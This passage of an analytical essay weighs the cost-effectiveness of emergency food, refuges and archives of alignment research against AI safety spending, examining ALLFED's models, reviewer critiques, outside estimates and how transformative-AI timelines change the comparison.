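The two electricity versions differ so much that they give little guidance. The preparations are more than 100 times as effective under the poll's figures as under Sandberg's, mainly because the audience expected the preparations to prevent 40% of the loss, while Sandberg expected 3%.

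### Weaknesses in the inputs

Three of the paper's four authors are associated with ALLFED, a nonprofit that researches how to feed people after disasters and could receive the money they recommend spending. Of the eight people who answered the food survey, four were ALLFED affiliates and two were co-authors of the paper. People who work on a solution may know it best but also tend to be optimistic about it. Sandberg's version is a useful check because he chose his inputs without seeing the other version's, though it is still one co-author's opinion.

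Three reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, gave *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* overall scores of 40, 65 and 80 out of 100. The harshest reviewer found it absurd on its face that $86 million could prevent about 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. The reviewer noted that the budget includes nothing for raw materials and that the model assumes food distribution would survive the war. The authors replied that they had counted only spending before the disaster, but agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low, and a higher cost would reduce the benefit per dollar proportionally.

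The same reviewer objected to using AI safety as the benchmark, because a weak case for AI safety would make emergency food look good by comparison even if it achieved little. The authors replied that they wanted to attract new money to resilience, not take any from AI safety.

The 42% loss from a nuclear war also looks too high. Suppose the chance of recovery is 95% and the AI risk is 10%. The earlier formula for a second approach then gives a loss of 4.5 percentage points if AI is equally dangerous after the war, and 14 points if the risk doubles. Sandberg's 7% lies between these. A loss of 42 points would require an AI risk of about 50% after the war, or survivors with much worse values.

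Outside estimates are less favourable. Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities estimated that a programme to test rapid food production would cost about $260 million per 0.01% reduction in existential risk, according to a comment on *Introducing Impact List*, a forum post about a website that ranks donors by the good their gifts do. That is $2.6 million per one-in-a-million reduction, more than 300 times the cost implied by Sandberg's figures. Buhl spent only about 20 hours on the estimate, and her 70% range runs from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion per 0.01%. The website's estimate for AI safety is $1.2 million per one-in-a-million reduction, about half Buhl's estimate for food.

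### Less time before transformative AI

Both models were built when AI safety received about $10 million a year and transformative AI seemed further away. According to the food paper, these preparations would lose their value once artificial general intelligence arrived, because it would either destroy humanity or provide better ways to survive a disaster. But Sandberg's 75-year figure is based on how slowly the world replaces its factories, and AI could arrive much sooner.

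Suppose transformative AI arrives at the end of 2040 and the preparations take two years. They then protect people for 12 years, and Sandberg's multiplication becomes:

0.5% × 12 × 7% × 20% = 0.084%

This is less than a sixth of the original 0.53%. If AI arrives at the end of 2029, the preparations provide only one year of protection and the result is 0.007%. If it arrives at the end of 2028, they provide no protection because they are not ready until then.

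In a 2026 comment on *Introducing Impact List*, one of the models' authors argued that other changes have roughly cancelled out the effect of shorter timelines. The models assumed total AI safety spending of $3 billion, and the author now expects far more, so each extra dollar should achieve less. The author also thinks the war in Ukraine and progress in AI have raised the yearly risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

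This is a reasonable argument if AI is more than a decade away. The models assume that a tenfold increase in total spending cuts the value of the next dollar to a tenth. Reducing the years of protection from 75 to 12 would therefore leave the comparison unchanged if AI safety spending reached about $19 billion. With only one year of protection, that spending would have to reach $225 billion. The assumed 5% AI risk is also half of Ord's estimate, and doubling it would double the value of AI safety spending.

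In the models, the two dangers occur in separate worlds, which Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A nuclear war could delay AI or change who builds it, so preparing for the war also affects the risk from AI. Emergency food could shorten that delay. Someone who thinks a second attempt at building AI would be much safer might even count this as a drawback, but it would be a terrible reason to let billions of people starve.

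### Lives saved whatever AI does

Emergency food would also save people alive today, a benefit that does not depend on what happens to AI afterwards. For disasters that cut the food supply by about 10%, the food paper cites a cost of $0.20 to $400 per expected life saved. It cites $16 to $12,000 for AI safety and $900 to $7,000 for the charities that GiveWell recommends.

*Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*, by the research group CEARCH, estimates that $1 million spent persuading a few key governments to plan for food distribution, trade and changes to farming would prevent 6,000 deaths on average, or one for about every $170. This is about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical GiveWell-recommended charity. Testing a food is less promising. CEARCH's *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* estimates that a pilot study has 14 times the value of a top charity on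 average, but a 53% chance of being worse than one. It also warns that the estimate is likely to fall with further research.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations count for nothing. Using Ord's estimates, they calculate a 17% chance that AI, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war will kill at least five billion people within a century. This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Counting only engineered pandemics and nuclear war, the same method gives about a 0.45% chance.

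American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. If a $100 million food programme reduced each American's risk of death by 0.001 percentage points, it would prevent about 3,400 deaths on average. That would be worth at least $34 billion, hundreds of times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that a government should not base its policy on the distant future alone. Doing so could justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people today for a tiny reduction in existential risk, and voters would reject that. They treat refuges as a special case, because a refuge does little for most people alive now but could greatly help later generations. They think governments should fund refuges when citizens are willing to pay for them. Archives of alignment research seem to be a similar case, so refuges and archives will probably depend more on philanthropists than emergency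 food does.

### When the money has to be spent

Resilience is useful only if people pay for it before the catastrophe. The world stores roughly half a year's food, which would run out before anyone could invent a new food, test it and build enough factories. Denkenberger and colleagues therefore recommend spending most of the money within a few years. Experts on biofuels and shortwave radio already exist, so a funder could put them to work quickly.

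Some AI safety money can wait. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines how much influence people have if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Later dates give people more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem, although the usual argument is for concentrating on the earliest date, because fewer others are preparing for it and the risk of AI taking over is higher. The effective altruism community's resources, for example, have grown by about 10–25% a year. If that continued from the end of 2026 to the end of 2035, they would be between 2.4 and 7.5 times as large.

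Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. Two Forethought researchers separately estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, bad values and failures of moral reflection. They multiplied these chances together to compare the value of the future after safe transitions in different years. One estimated that the future would be 29% more valuable after a transition in 2035 than after one in 2027, and the other estimated 54%. They found an even larger advantage for 2035 over 2045, mainly because they expected China to have more influence by 2045.

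Forethought concludes that experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably work on shorter timelines, while funders should focus on dates closer to 2035. For work on improving the future after a safe transition, it tentatively favours 2045. These judgements are rough, and the two researchers say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

Catastrophes play a small part in these estimates. The researchers put the chance of avoiding a major catastrophe over the next century, other than an AI takeover or a seizure of power, at 97% and 98.5% if AI research is automated in 2027, and at 95% and 95.5% if it is automated in 2045. Longer timelines therefore make resilience more valuable, but catastrophes are still not the main threat to the future.

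A funder who expects transformative AI in about 2035 could sensibly pay for emergency food now and invest part of the AI safety budget for later. A funder who expects it by 2028 has little reason to do either, because the food would arrive too late and the invested money would have no time to grow.

### The best investment or a small hedge

Catastrophes could explain many of the futures in which AI is late, but a funder has to choose before knowing whether AI will be late. If the risk of a catastrophe is 0.5% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 12 years is about 94%. AI safety spending could be useful whenever no catastrophe happens, while spending on resilience would be useful mainly in the other 6% of cases. Resilience is therefore the better purchase only if it does more than about 16 times as much good in the 6% as AI safety does in the 94%.

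Spending on food and power resilience could compare well with spending on AI safety, because a catastrophe would do great damage and few people are preparing for one. The table compares emergency food with AI safety, assuming that AI safety costs $1.2 million per one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk. It keeps Sandberg's assumptions that a catastrophe would destroy 7% of humanity's potential and that the preparations would prevent a fifth of this loss. Numbers above 1 mean that emergency food is more cost-effective.

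| Yearly chance of catastrophe | One year of protection for $100 million | 12 years of protection for $100 million | 12 years of protection for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.08 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5% | 0.8 | 10 | 1 |
| 2% | 3 | 36 | 4 |

Emergency food is clearly the better investment if the yearly risk is 0.5% or more, AI is at least a decade away and $100 million is enough. If AI arrives at the end of 2029, food is the worse investment unless the yearly risk is above about 0.6%. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05%, food is only as good an investment as AI safety, even with 12 years of protection. If Sandberg was too optimistic about how much of the loss food would prevent, every number in the table falls in proportion.

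Even where emergency food is the best use of the next dollar, it should get only a fairly small budget, as a hedge. With the diminishing returns assumed in the models, the last dollar of the first $100 million does only about a fifth as much good as the average dollar. In the middle case, the average dollar does ten times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety, so the last one does about twice as much. Spending should then rise to about $200 million, where another dollar would do equally well in either field. That is less than a tenth of the $3 billion assumed for AI safety in the models.

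Refuges designed to prevent extinction have a weaker case. On Hanson's figures, halving the number of survivors needed to save humanity would reduce the risk of extinction by about one in two million a year, or six in a million over 12 years. The same reduction would cost about $7 million through AI safety spending. A refuge that costs much more than that is a poor investment unless mirror bacteria or some other threat makes near-extinction far more likely than Hanson assumed.

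Archives need to achieve much less because they cost so little. A $100,000 project to store alignment research on film and paper would be as cost-effective as AI safety spending if it reduced existential risk by one in 12 million. If the chance of a worldwide collapse before transformative AI is 1%, the archive would need about a one-in-120,000 chance of preventing a later AI catastrophe in the event of a collapse. That is an easy requirement to meet even for someone who expects transformative AI within a few years, provided that people make the copies soon. A second $100,000 would probably add much less, because the first would already have paid for copies in many places.
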